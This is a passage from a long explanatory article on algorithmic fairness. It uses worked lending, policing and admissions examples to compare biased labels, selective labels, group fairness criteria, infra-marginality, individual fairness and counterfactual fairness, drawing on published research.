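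Arrests probably misrepresent crime more for some offences than for others. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) describes ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for offenders. For violent crime, the earlier studies it reviews suggest that police are at least as likely to arrest white offenders as Black ones overall. In its own analysis, the chance of arrest for a violent crime still varied with the offender's race and with features of the offence.

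The law professor Ignacio Cofone (2025) takes a different view of the evidence in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, citing a meta-analysis in which police were consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. Both findings could be correct, because many offenders never become suspects. They matter for anyone who wants to correct a risk score, because an adjustment that suits drug arrests could be too large for violent crime, or even go in the wrong direction.

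### Outcomes that nobody observes

A label can also be missing. A lender does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and a court does not learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes appear in the data. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are known only for cases that an agency chose to investigate.

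The hypothetical lender with two groups of applicants shows how this can hide a disparity. Of the applicants it approved, 400 in group A and 160 in group B repaid. Suppose the lender tests a new model on these borrowers, and the model would approve 300 and 120 of them respectively. The measured true positive rate is 75% in both groups. But the lender had also rejected 100 people in group A and 40 in group B who would have repaid. If the new model would approve all of these people in group A and none in group B, its actual true positive rates are 400/500 = 80% and 120/200 = 60%. If it would do the reverse, they are 60% and 80%. The test found no gap, but the actual gap could be as large as 20 percentage points in either direction.

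*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair the algorithms were for applicants as a whole.

Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes. One way is to assume that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded details. The assumption fails if the decision-maker knew something that the records omit. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) considers this likely for judges' decisions about pretrial release. A detained defendant may then be riskier than a released one with an identical file.

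Another approach is to seek conclusions that hold whatever the missing outcomes are. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) does this when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means similar selection rates, which are easier to handle because they do not depend on outcomes. The observed data are sometimes enough to prove that an existing system is needlessly inaccurate or unfair. In those cases, Liu and colleagues can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, for every possible set of missing outcomes. They have not yet published an application to real data.

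### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Many researchers and companies hold that making a system fairer makes it less accurate. Mathematically, if a developer has already found the most accurate model available, adding a fairness requirement can't improve its accuracy and may reduce it. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, found that the trade-off could be large in data on defendants from Broward County, Florida.

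Cofone calls the general claim a myth, partly because developers can often choose among many models with similar accuracy, some of them fairer than others. The main argument is that accuracy is always relative to a label, so a model that gets worse at predicting arrests may get better at predicting crime.

We can test this with the policing example. Suppose a court requires the tool to flag the same number of people in each group. Its developers could comply in at least three ways, with different effects on the share of the 2,000 people the tool classifies correctly.

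| Change to the tool | Accuracy about arrests | Accuracy about offending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% |
| Also flag 60 offenders in the lightly policed group whom police did not arrest | 97% | 96% |
| Also flag 60 people at random in the lightly policed group whom police did not arrest | 97% | About 91% |
| Stop flagging 60 people in the heavily policed group | 97% | 90% |

All three changes appear to lower accuracy by three percentage points, but the first makes the tool more accurate about crime, while the other two make it less accurate. Cofone is therefore right that lower accuracy on the label does not prove that the tool has become less accurate about crime. But a biased label does not guarantee that a change will make the tool more accurate either. To make the first change, the developers would need to distinguish offenders who escaped arrest from innocent people, and arrest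 records may not allow this. Cofone acknowledges that a fairness adjustment can correct too much or too little.

A fairness requirement provably helps under some conditions. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, consider a case where the records are accurate for an advantaged group but not for a disadvantaged one. Suppose the best hiring rule would accept 90 disadvantaged applicants, of whom 60 would succeed and 30 would fail. If the records omit two thirds of the successes, they contain 20 successes and 30 failures, and a model that minimises errors on these records will reject all 90 applicants.

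Now suppose the model must have the same true positive rate in both groups. It can no longer reject every disadvantaged applicant unless it also rejects every advantaged applicant who would succeed, which would cause too many errors. The best rule still meets the requirement, because the successes are missing at random, so the rule accepts the same share of those that remain. Blum and Stangl prove that a model trained this way recovers the best rule, and that the same holds if the records mislabel some successes as failures.

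The proof assumes that the best rule accepts the same share of each group and makes errors equally often in both, which implies equal base rates. It also assumes that the labels are not too noisy and that the advantaged group is large enough. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extend the result to many other kinds of data, but they still assume that the most accurate model is fair to begin with. The two sides in the dispute over arrests disagree about roughly this assumption, and the biased records cannot settle it.

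*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025), a study of COMPAS, concludes that fairness constraints do not necessarily make predictions of reoffending less accurate, because the constraints can correct for racial disparities in rearrest data. Since the outcome in the data is rearrest, this conclusion depends on how far arrests differ from offending.

Cofone proposes that a real trade-off between fairness and accuracy requires three things: a definition of fairness that does not incorporate accuracy, a label that closely tracks the true outcome, and a label that is not biased. The first condition is too strict. Cofone argues that equalised odds cannot conflict with accuracy because it compares error rates, but two groups can have equal error rates that are both high. If a diagnostic model works better for one group, its developers can equalise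 the error rates by making it worse for that group.

Accuracy and fairness can also improve together. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) studies models whose scores match the frequency of the outcome in the whole population. It shows that a weighted sum of two kinds of unfairness, miscalibration within groups and unequal errors between them, equals a total that can be calculated. For yes-or-no outcomes, this total is the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are represented among people with and without the outcome. Reducing the error therefore reduces the total unfairness. But the identity applies to whatever outcome is in the data. The total is zero for the perfect predictor of arrests, even though that predictor flags 50% of offenders in one group and 80% in the other.

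### When a label is good enough

Some labels are close to what matters. A missed payment is fairly close to what a lender cares about, which is losing money. Cofone's example is software that detects skin cancer in photographs, where a biopsy can confirm the diagnosis. Melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. Demographic parity would require the software to report cancer equally often in people with lighter and darker skin, which would lead to missed cancers or unnecessary biopsies, so there is a real trade-off between parity and accuracy here. But biopsy results exist only for patients whom a doctor decided to test, so this label can be selective too.

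When no single label is good enough, researchers can try to model the error. Boeschoten and colleagues treat a patient's true health as an unobserved quantity that affects several imperfect measures, including costs, the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood tests. Their model estimates health from what these measures have in common, and predicts it with race set to the same value for everyone. In the synthetic hospital data, this largely removed the difference in illness between Black and white patients with the same score. The model can also estimate the error in each measure. By its estimate, white patients' costs were 21.9% higher than those of equally healthy Black patients.

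The method assumes that the measures are independent of one another once true health is taken into account, which could be false. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have low costs and few diagnosed conditions despite being ill, so the model could wrongly estimate that they are healthy. Blood tests help because their results do not depend on how much anyone has spent on the patient. Such a measure is harder to find for crime because charges and convictions usually follow an arrest, so they also miss offenders whom the police never caught.

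## Comparing groups by selection rates, error rates and predictive value

Even when everyone accepts the label, an auditor has to decide which rates should be equal across groups. Most research concerns five criteria. Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay, and equalised odds also requires it to approve the same share of those who would not. Predictive parity requires approved borrowers to repay equally often in every group. Calibration within groups applies to scores rather than decisions, and requires applicants with the same score to repay equally often in every group.

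The table applies these criteria to the hypothetical lender's decisions about groups A and B. *D* = 1 means the lender approves an applicant, *Y* = 1 means the applicant would repay, *S* is the applicant's score, and the vertical bar means "among".

| Criterion | Formula | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(*D* = 1 ∣ A) = P(*D* = 1 ∣ B) | 50% | 32% | No |
| Equal opportunity | P(*D* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 1, A) = P(*D* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 1, B) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
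| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and P(*D* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 0, A) = P(*D* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 0, B) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *D* = 1, A) = P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *D* = 1, B) | 80% | 50% | No |
| Calibration within groups | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *S* = *s*, A) = P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *S* = *s*, B) for every score *s* | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores | Unknown |

We cannot tell from the lender's decisions whether its scores are calibrated. Suppose it approved everyone with a score above 0.4, and that in group A everyone approved had a score of 0.8 and everyone rejected had 0.2, while in group B those scores were 0.5 and 0.06. Each score would match the share of people with that score who repay, so the scores would be calibrated. The decisions would still fail predictive parity, because 80% of approved applicants would repay in group A and 50% in group B.

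### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity is the only one of these criteria that does not depend on whether people repay, so it may appeal to someone who distrusts the repayment records. It was influential in early computer science research on discrimination and is common in hiring because of the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on selection rates.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, ask when demographic parity is morally right. They start from two opposing assumptions that the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and colleagues had described. The first, called "what you see is what you get", is that recorded differences between groups reflect real ones. If so, demographic parity would force an institution to treat equally able people differently. The second is that the groups are really alike and the records misrepresent them, for example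 because a test understates one group's ability. If so, equal selection rates would correct the distortion.

Hertweck and colleagues point out that "alike" could mean that the groups have equal abilities now, or that they were born with equal potential but some had less chance to develop it. They give an example from Reuben Binns, in which credit records show women repaying less often than men. If lenders overlooked men's late payments, the records are misleading. But if women find it harder to repay because they are more likely to raise children alone, the records are accurate, and the difference comes from what Hertweck and colleagues call "life's bias".

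People are not responsible for being mismeasured or for the circumstances they were born into, which is a reason to correct for both. But people disagree about which circumstances are unjust. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality that people are not responsible for and that institutions could prevent. Others think that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nobody an injustice, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and raises those children's test scores. This suggests that demographic parity is right if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either the measurements are biased or the difference in their circumstances is unjust.

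Hertweck and colleagues then argue that even this rule fails. Suppose discrimination forces one group to live near polluting factories, and the pollution gives more of its babies a severe disorder. A prenatal therapy cures the disorder but causes migraines, and a test predicts perfectly who needs it. Doctors would treat more people from the polluted neighbourhoods. The inequality is unjust, but nobody has reason to want a different decision, and treating both groups at the same rate would require at least one mistake.

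Hertweck and colleagues' other counterexample involves drones that rescue people from floods. Sending the drones to a crowded city saves the most lives, but leaves people in the suburbs, who mostly belong to another group, with a tenth of the chance of rescue. No injustice led people to live where they do, yet everyone has an equal claim to be saved. They admit that this case is less decisive and recommend a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

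Most lending differs from the therapy example because most rejected applicants want the loan, whereas people who don't need the therapy don't want it. But a loan can also harm someone who cannot repay it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that an institution can achieve demographic parity while choosing badly. The hypothetical lender could keep its decisions for group A and approve 500 people from group B at random. It would then approve 50% of each group, but about 400 of its borrowers in group B would default. Even if it chose those 500 with perfect information, at least 300 would default, because only 200 people in the group would repay. Someone who thinks the difference in base rates is unjust could accept some defaults to correct it, but might also prefer a remedy that does not leave people in debt.

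### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity as alternatives. The moral idea behind equal opportunity is that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Group membership may affect decisions only through its connection with the outcome. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria, even though it would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

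They also argue that equalised odds rightly places the burden of poor predictions on the decision-maker. A lender that predicts repayment well for one group and badly for another must either lower its performance for the first group to match the second or collect better information.

These criteria suit someone who thinks the outcome is a fair basis for the decision. They don't help the 800 people in group B who would not repay, even if past discrimination is why they can't.

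In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that error rates are also a poor guide to how a group is faring. Suppose 500 defendants from one group would not commit a violent crime if released, and a court detains 100 of them. The false positive rate is 20%. Prosecutors then start charging members of the group with minor drug offences, which brings in another 500 people who pose no danger, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls to 10%, although the same 100 people are in jail and 500 more face charges.

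Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the claim that a higher false positive rate shows a need for better information. In COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, predictions of violent reoffending separated higher-risk from lower-risk defendants about equally well for Black and white people. The chance of ranking a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not was 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, yet Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. When the researchers discarded information about Black defendants, the false positive rates became equal only once that chance had fallen to 57% for Black defendants, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

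A court could instead equalise the rates by using different thresholds. If the best threshold for detention were a 25% risk, the least harmful way to equalise them would be to detain white defendants at 17% and Black defendants at 31%. (One sentence in the paper reverses these figures, but its explanation only makes sense with the figures given here.) The court would detain some white defendants unnecessarily and release some Black defendants whose likely victims live in their own communities. This argument depends on the risk estimates, which are based on arrests.

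### Equal predictive value and calibrated scores

Predictive parity fits the view that an institution should demand the same standard of everyone. The economist Gary Becker argued that, without discrimination, loans to minority and white borrowers should be repaid equally often. If minority borrowers repay more often, the lender has probably approved only exceptionally well-qualified ones. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes how researchers have applied this "outcome test" to lending, hiring and policing. In their reply to ProPublica, the developers of COMPAS similarly argued that error rates were a flawed measure of fairness and that predictive values, which were equal for Black and white defendants, were a better one.

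By Becker's reasoning, the hypothetical lender is too strict with group A, because 80% of its borrowers in that group repay, compared with 50% in group B. The lender could achieve predictive parity by approving only 20 people from group B, 16 of whom (80%) would repay, but it would then turn away 184 of the 200 people in group B who would have repaid. Someone who cares about the chances of qualified applicants would consider this much worse than the original decisions.

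The case for calibration is that a given score should indicate the same risk for everyone. Otherwise, a single threshold can be stricter for some people than for others. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, in a 2023 revision of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the example of COMPAS scores that ignore sex. About 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a judge who relied on the scores would treat women more harshly than equally risky men. Criminologists usually check risk scores for calibration.

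A lender can still discriminate with calibrated scores. Suppose that 90% of applicants in one postcode repay and 60% in another, with no difference between Black and white applicants within either postcode. Most Black applicants live in the second. A bank that scores people only by postcode and requires a score of at least 0.86 will reject everyone in the second postcode, including people whose incomes and payment histories show that they are very likely to repay. The scores are calibrated even though the bank has ignored the details that would distinguish these applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

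### Different error rates under one threshold

Groups can have different error rates even when a lender has accurate scores and applies the same rule to everyone. For example, suppose groups C and D each have 1,000 applicants, half of whom would repay. In group C, 500 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 500 have a 10% chance. In group D, 500 have a 70% chance and 500 have a 30% chance. The lender approves everyone with a chance of repaying above 60%.

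| Rate | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 450/500 = 90% | 350/500 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 50/500 = 10% | 150/500 = 30% |
| Predictive value | 450/500 = 90% | 350/500 = 70% |

This problem is called infra-marginality. A threshold determines how the lender treats people at the margin between approval and rejection, but error rates and predictive values also depend on how far everyone else is from that margin. Differences in base rates usually cause the same problem, because they also change how risk is distributed.

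Corbett-Davies and colleagues used survey data on about 15,000 US adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race. If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the figures would be 79% and 67%. To test 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, while some white Americans would be given a test that wasn't worth having. The paper also proves that, for almost all possible distributions of risk, the most beneficial policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

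This argument works well for screening, because doctors can test as many people as they like and each patient gains from an accurate decision. The case of groups C and D is less clear. An applicant who would repay has a 30% chance of rejection in group D, compared with 10% in group C, because the lender's information about group D is less revealing. A supporter of a single threshold sees nothing unfair in this, while a supporter of equalised odds thinks the lender should bear the cost. The lender may also be to blame for the poor information. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, note that lenders who practised redlining ignored important evidence of creditworthiness.

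Infra-marginality makes it hard to detect a double standard from outcomes alone. In the example of groups C and D, the lender would wrongly appear to hold group C to a higher standard under Becker's test, because a larger share of group C's borrowers repay.

Gaebler and Goel propose combining the outcome test with a comparison of selection rates. They infer that a lender holds a group to a higher standard only if the group gets fewer loans and its borrowers repay more often. They prove that this inference is correct if one group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repaying increases. The condition held approximately in data on lending, law school applicants, defendants and police stops, although those data only partly captured what the decision-makers knew. When they applied the method to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination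 against Black and Hispanic people in decisions to search. The method would not show that the original lender discriminated, because group B gets fewer loans but its borrowers also repay less often.

Another approach compares only people at the threshold. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) defines a system as "marginal outcome fair" if people whose scores are exactly at the threshold have the same average outcome in each group. This addresses the double standard directly, but few people have that score, so an auditor needs a lot of data or a model of how outcomes vary near the threshold.

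*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people allow for underlying differences when they judge fairness. It asked 85 participants to imagine a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B.

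When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy in the final system. When the separate models differed, participants on average gave the highest rating to the system that kept the difference. Its lead was statistically significant over equal accuracy at the average level, but less certain over equal accuracy at the higher level. This is surprising because 88% accuracy for both races would have helped Race B without harming Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models as a reference point. Participants also seemed more willing to accept a difference when the race with less training data had the more accurate model, since a shortage of data could not explain the gap.

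The study is only indirect evidence about infra-marginality because participants saw the models' accuracy but not the distribution of risk or the threshold. Most participants had some technical background. The researchers kept responses from only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey, mainly because many did not finish it or gave inconsistent answers.

### The same criteria in educational testing

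US testing researchers had described most of these criteria by 1976. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this research to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether tests for jobs and university places were discriminatory.

In 1966, Anne Cleary defined a test as biased against a group if a common formula for predicting performance from scores gives predictions that are consistently too high or too low for that group. Bias in this sense is close to a lack of calibration. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias against Black students. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

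Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test. He proposed that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. The hypothetical lender approves 500 people in group A, where 500 would repay, and 320 in group B, where 200 would. By Thorndike's standard, the lender favours group B, even though it satisfies equalised odds and approves a smaller share of that group. The same year, Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass proposed comparing people at the threshold, much as *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* does.

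Richard Darlington, also in 1971, compared four criteria by expressing them as correlations. Suppose that performance at college has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. Each criterion then allows a different correlation between group membership and test scores.

| Criterion | Calculation | Correlation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | 0.2 | 0.2 |
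| A relative of equalised odds | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A relative of demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

If the test were less accurate, Cleary's criterion would allow a larger gap between the groups' scores, while the criterion related to equalised odds would allow a smaller one. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or performance is unrelated to group membership. His result was an early form of the impossibility theorems that computer scientists proved decades later.

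Nancy Cole described what is now called equal opportunity in 1973, and Robert Linn described predictive parity. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equalised odds but did not recommend it, partly because they thought it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that it does not. The hypothetical lender is a counterexample, since its error rates are the same for both groups although their base rates are 50% and 20%.

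Research on such definitions almost stopped after 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell think this was mainly because the criteria conflicted and researchers had no clear way to choose between them. Linn wrote that each criterion contained hidden value judgments that people needed to discuss openly. Novick and Petersen worried that the criteria distracted from the real problem of finding a rational basis for helping disadvantaged people. They preferred to weigh the costs and benefits of each decision, including the social benefit of reducing disadvantage. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the work lost touch with the practical needs of politics and the law. Their account rests largely on what the researchers themselves wrote, and they do not test it against other explanations.

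Some researchers instead checked whether people of equal ability from different groups were equally likely to answer an individual test question correctly. This was easier to study because test makers controlled the questions and could use the overall test score to estimate ability. Test makers still use this method.

The criteria do not seem to have replaced the public's idea of fairness. Cole wrote in 2001 that the profession and the general public still often disagreed about what was fair. In 1981, the US Employment Service began ranking job applicants only against others of the same ethnic group, so that a common cut-off would select a similar share of each group. This practice, known as race-norming, was introduced without public debate. It was highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

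## Treating similar people alike, and asking what would have happened otherwise

A lender can satisfy equalised odds and still treat people arbitrarily. For example, it could use month of birth to choose which creditworthy applicants to reject without changing its error rates. Two other approaches judge decisions about individuals. Individual fairness compares an applicant with similar applicants, while counterfactual fairness compares an applicant with the same person in an imagined world where they belong to another group.

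### A limit on how differently a system may treat two people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a similarity measure *d*, which gives every pair of people a distance between 0 (alike for the purposes of this decision) and 1 (completely different). The system *M* gives each person a probability of each outcome. It is fair if, for every two people *x* and *y*,

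*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *D* measures how far apart their probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest version of *D* is the difference between their chances of approval.

Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of repaying a loan and Ben has an 80% chance, and that the distance between two applicants is the difference between these figures, here 0.1. The lender can approve Ana for certain and Ben with a probability of 90%. It cannot approve Ana for certain and reject Ben outright, as a lender with a threshold of 86% would. Any fixed threshold breaks the condition if people just above and just below it count as similar, so the lender would need a lottery in which the chance of approval rises gradually with the score. This could be expensive, because a lender that approves everyone who is certain to repay must give people with a 50% chance of repaying at least a 50%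 chance of a loan, even if it expects to lose money on them. A distance measure that placed the same people further apart would allow sharper distinctions.

The condition does not determine who should get a loan, and a lender could satisfy it by rejecting everyone. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the lender choose the decisions that suit it best, provided they meet the condition. They also prove that the condition guarantees roughly equal selection rates only when the two groups as a whole are close on the similarity measure.

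### The moral question inside the similarity measure

Now suppose Ben's chance of repaying is only 60%, because discrimination by employers has kept his income low. The distance between him and Ana is 0.3, so the lender may give her a 90% chance of approval and him a 60% chance. A regulator who thinks the effects of discrimination should not count against Ben might add 20 percentage points to his chance of repaying when comparing him with Ana. The distance then falls to 0.1, and the same decisions become unfair because the chances of approval still differ by 0.3. Dwork and colleagues allow for such adjustments, and note that some US colleges add points to the test scores of disadvantaged applicants.

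The argument is now about how similar Ben is to Ana, rather than what he is owed. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the principle of consistency empty without an idea of fairness that defines which cases are similar. Jacobs and Wallach consider similarity between people, like fairness itself, an essentially contested construct.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the measure is one of the hardest parts of their framework. They expect it to be "society's current best approximation", and want it to be public and open to revision. Because they do not trust the company making the decisions, they imagine that a regulator would usually impose the measure or a civil rights organisation would propose it.

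### Asking people who is similar

Researchers have tried to derive the measure from human judgments. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, relies on a "fairness arbiter" who knows the field and has no explicit biases, which leaves open how to find such a person. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) questions whether experts can state how similar two people are, and uses only their judgments of who is equally deserving. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) uses comparisons among three people and still describes the lack of a suitable measure as a long-standing barrier.

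Most of the experiments use real defendants' records, and people agree only moderately about which defendants are similar. In *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026), ten people judged whether the defendants in each of 500 pairs were similar, once for Black defendants and once for white ones. Agreement was 0.55 and 0.51 respectively, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement.

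In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), 43 students each saw 50 pairs of defendants and marked the pairs they thought a tool should treat equally. The researchers then trained a model to satisfy each student's choices. It could satisfy some students' choices with little loss of accuracy, but others only by making its predictions increasingly random. The number of pairs a student marked explained only part of this variation. None of the students was a defendant, and the researchers warn against basing policy on the results.

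Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, had 20 people who had served on juries rate how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend. Similarity measures learned from these ratings predicted other ratings slightly better than a plain distance between the defendants' records, and were clearly better at ranking which defendants were most similar. But this method treats two people as similar if they seem equally risky, whether or not they deserve the same treatment. The jurors also disagreed about how to treat high-risk defendants. Of the defendants each considered extremely likely to reoffend, one juror would have granted bail to 76.5% and another to none.

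People may also reject the principle, or at least the way researchers apply it. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 participants pairs of defendants with very similar criminal histories, one labelled low-risk and the other high-risk. Participants rated this fair between 54% and 58% of the time, and also showing them the defendants' race, sex or age made no significant difference. The researchers treat each such rating as a fault in the similarity measure. Participants may instead have thought a small difference, such as two convictions rather than one, justified a different label. The researchers conclude that the measure should include age and sex but not race. Since the ratings did not differ significantly by feature, that conclusion rests on participants' written comments and further arguments,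 some of them legal.

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked people how to divide $50,000 between two loan applicants. When the applicants' repayment rates were 55% and 50%, participants thought an equal split was fairer than giving everything to the better applicant, but they did not clearly think so at any larger gap. In a second experiment, participants also saw the applicants' race. At rates of 70% and 40%, they preferred an equal split to giving everything to the better applicant only if that applicant was white. The researchers interpret this as support for affirmative action.

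Even an agreed measure can have little effect on decisions. Shah asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents how far apart similar defendants' risk scores could acceptably be, and estimated typical limits of about 4 and 6 percentage points. Training a model to these limits, rather than to a looser limit of 10 points, cut violations from 22% to 3% and lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. Shah then moved every score from the looser model towards 50%, shrinking all the gaps to a tenth of their size. This removed every observed violation, but each defendant stayed on the same side of a 50% threshold, so a court using that threshold would detain the same people. Dwork and colleagues' condition would rule this out if it covered the decisions as well as the scores.

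### The same person in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair if a person would have received the same one had they belonged to a different group. Let *Ŷ*(*a*) be the prediction for someone in group *a*, and *Ŷ*(*a*′) the prediction the same person would have received in group *a*′. For a person whose actual details are *x* and actual group is *a*, the definition requires

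P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* ∣ *x*, *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* ∣ *x*, *a*)

for every prediction *y* and every other group *a*′. Changing the group also changes whatever the group causes. To work out what that is, a researcher needs a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second.

A hypothetical segregated district sends white children to well-funded schools and Black children to poorly funded ones. A well-funded school adds 10 points to a pupil's score on a later entrance test, and a law school admits anyone who scores at least 70. In the diagram, arrows run from race to school, from school to test score, and from test score to admission. Another arrow runs from ability to test score, but none runs from race to ability.

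A Black applicant scores 65, and the law school rejects her. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer what the diagram leaves hidden. Her school added nothing to her score, so her ability is 65.
2. Change her race in the diagram, which moves her to a well-funded school.
3. Recalculate her score, which is now 75.

The law school would have admitted the applicant had her race been different, so its decision is counterfactually unfair. Deleting race from its records would not change the decision, because her test score also reflects the effect of the school she attended before. The law school could meet the counterfactual standard by subtracting 10 points from the scores of applicants from well-funded schools.

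Real records do not show how many points to subtract. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 US law students. They believed that race and sex affected both the students' earlier grades and their entrance scores, so they could not use those grades or scores directly. One model estimated a hidden quantity called knowledge. Another used only the part of the grades and scores that race and sex did not predict. The two models' typical errors were 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used race, sex, grades and scores.

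Both models assume that the hidden quantity does not depend on race, which is close to the assumption of equal potential that Hertweck and colleagues examined in the case for demographic parity. If this assumption is true, a school that selects on the hidden quantity will also admit similar shares of each race. The data cannot confirm it, because infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same records, and even experiments on every variable would not identify the right one. Kusner and colleagues call the untestable parts of such a model conjectures. *FairPFN* (2025) describes later frameworks that require less complete knowledge of the diagram.

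The definition can also prevent a lender from using an accurate prediction. Suppose a prejudiced employer refuses to hire a qualified person, who then defaults on a loan. A perfect prediction of default would satisfy equalised odds but fail counterfactual fairness, because the person would have had a job, and might have repaid, if they had belonged to another group.

### Which causal paths are unfair

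People disagree about whether every effect of race or sex is unfair. In a well-known 1970s case, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of men and 35% of women who applied to its graduate school. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The usual diagram of this case has one arrow from sex directly to admission and a second path from sex through choice of department to admission.

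*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) proposes a hypothetical change to a person's sex that applies only along the causal paths someone has labelled unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that this is the same as counterfactual fairness if every path is unfair. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, states that the effect of sex on admission through choice of department is not unfair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that discrimination law exists to address the pressures that make mathematics a male subject. The two sides can accept the same admissions figures and causal diagram and still disagree about whether this path is fair.

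Risk scores raise the same issue. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) separates the direct effect of race on a score from its effect through a defendant's prior record. Someone who thinks police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct will consider the second effect unfair, but a court that accepts the record without question will not.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) says path-specific fairness lets institutions decide which causal paths are admissible. Berkeley could then have cleared itself by approving the path through choice of department. Dwork and colleagues proposed that an outside body set the similarity measure, and it would be sensible for an outside body to decide which causal paths are admissible too.

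### Whether race is a cause

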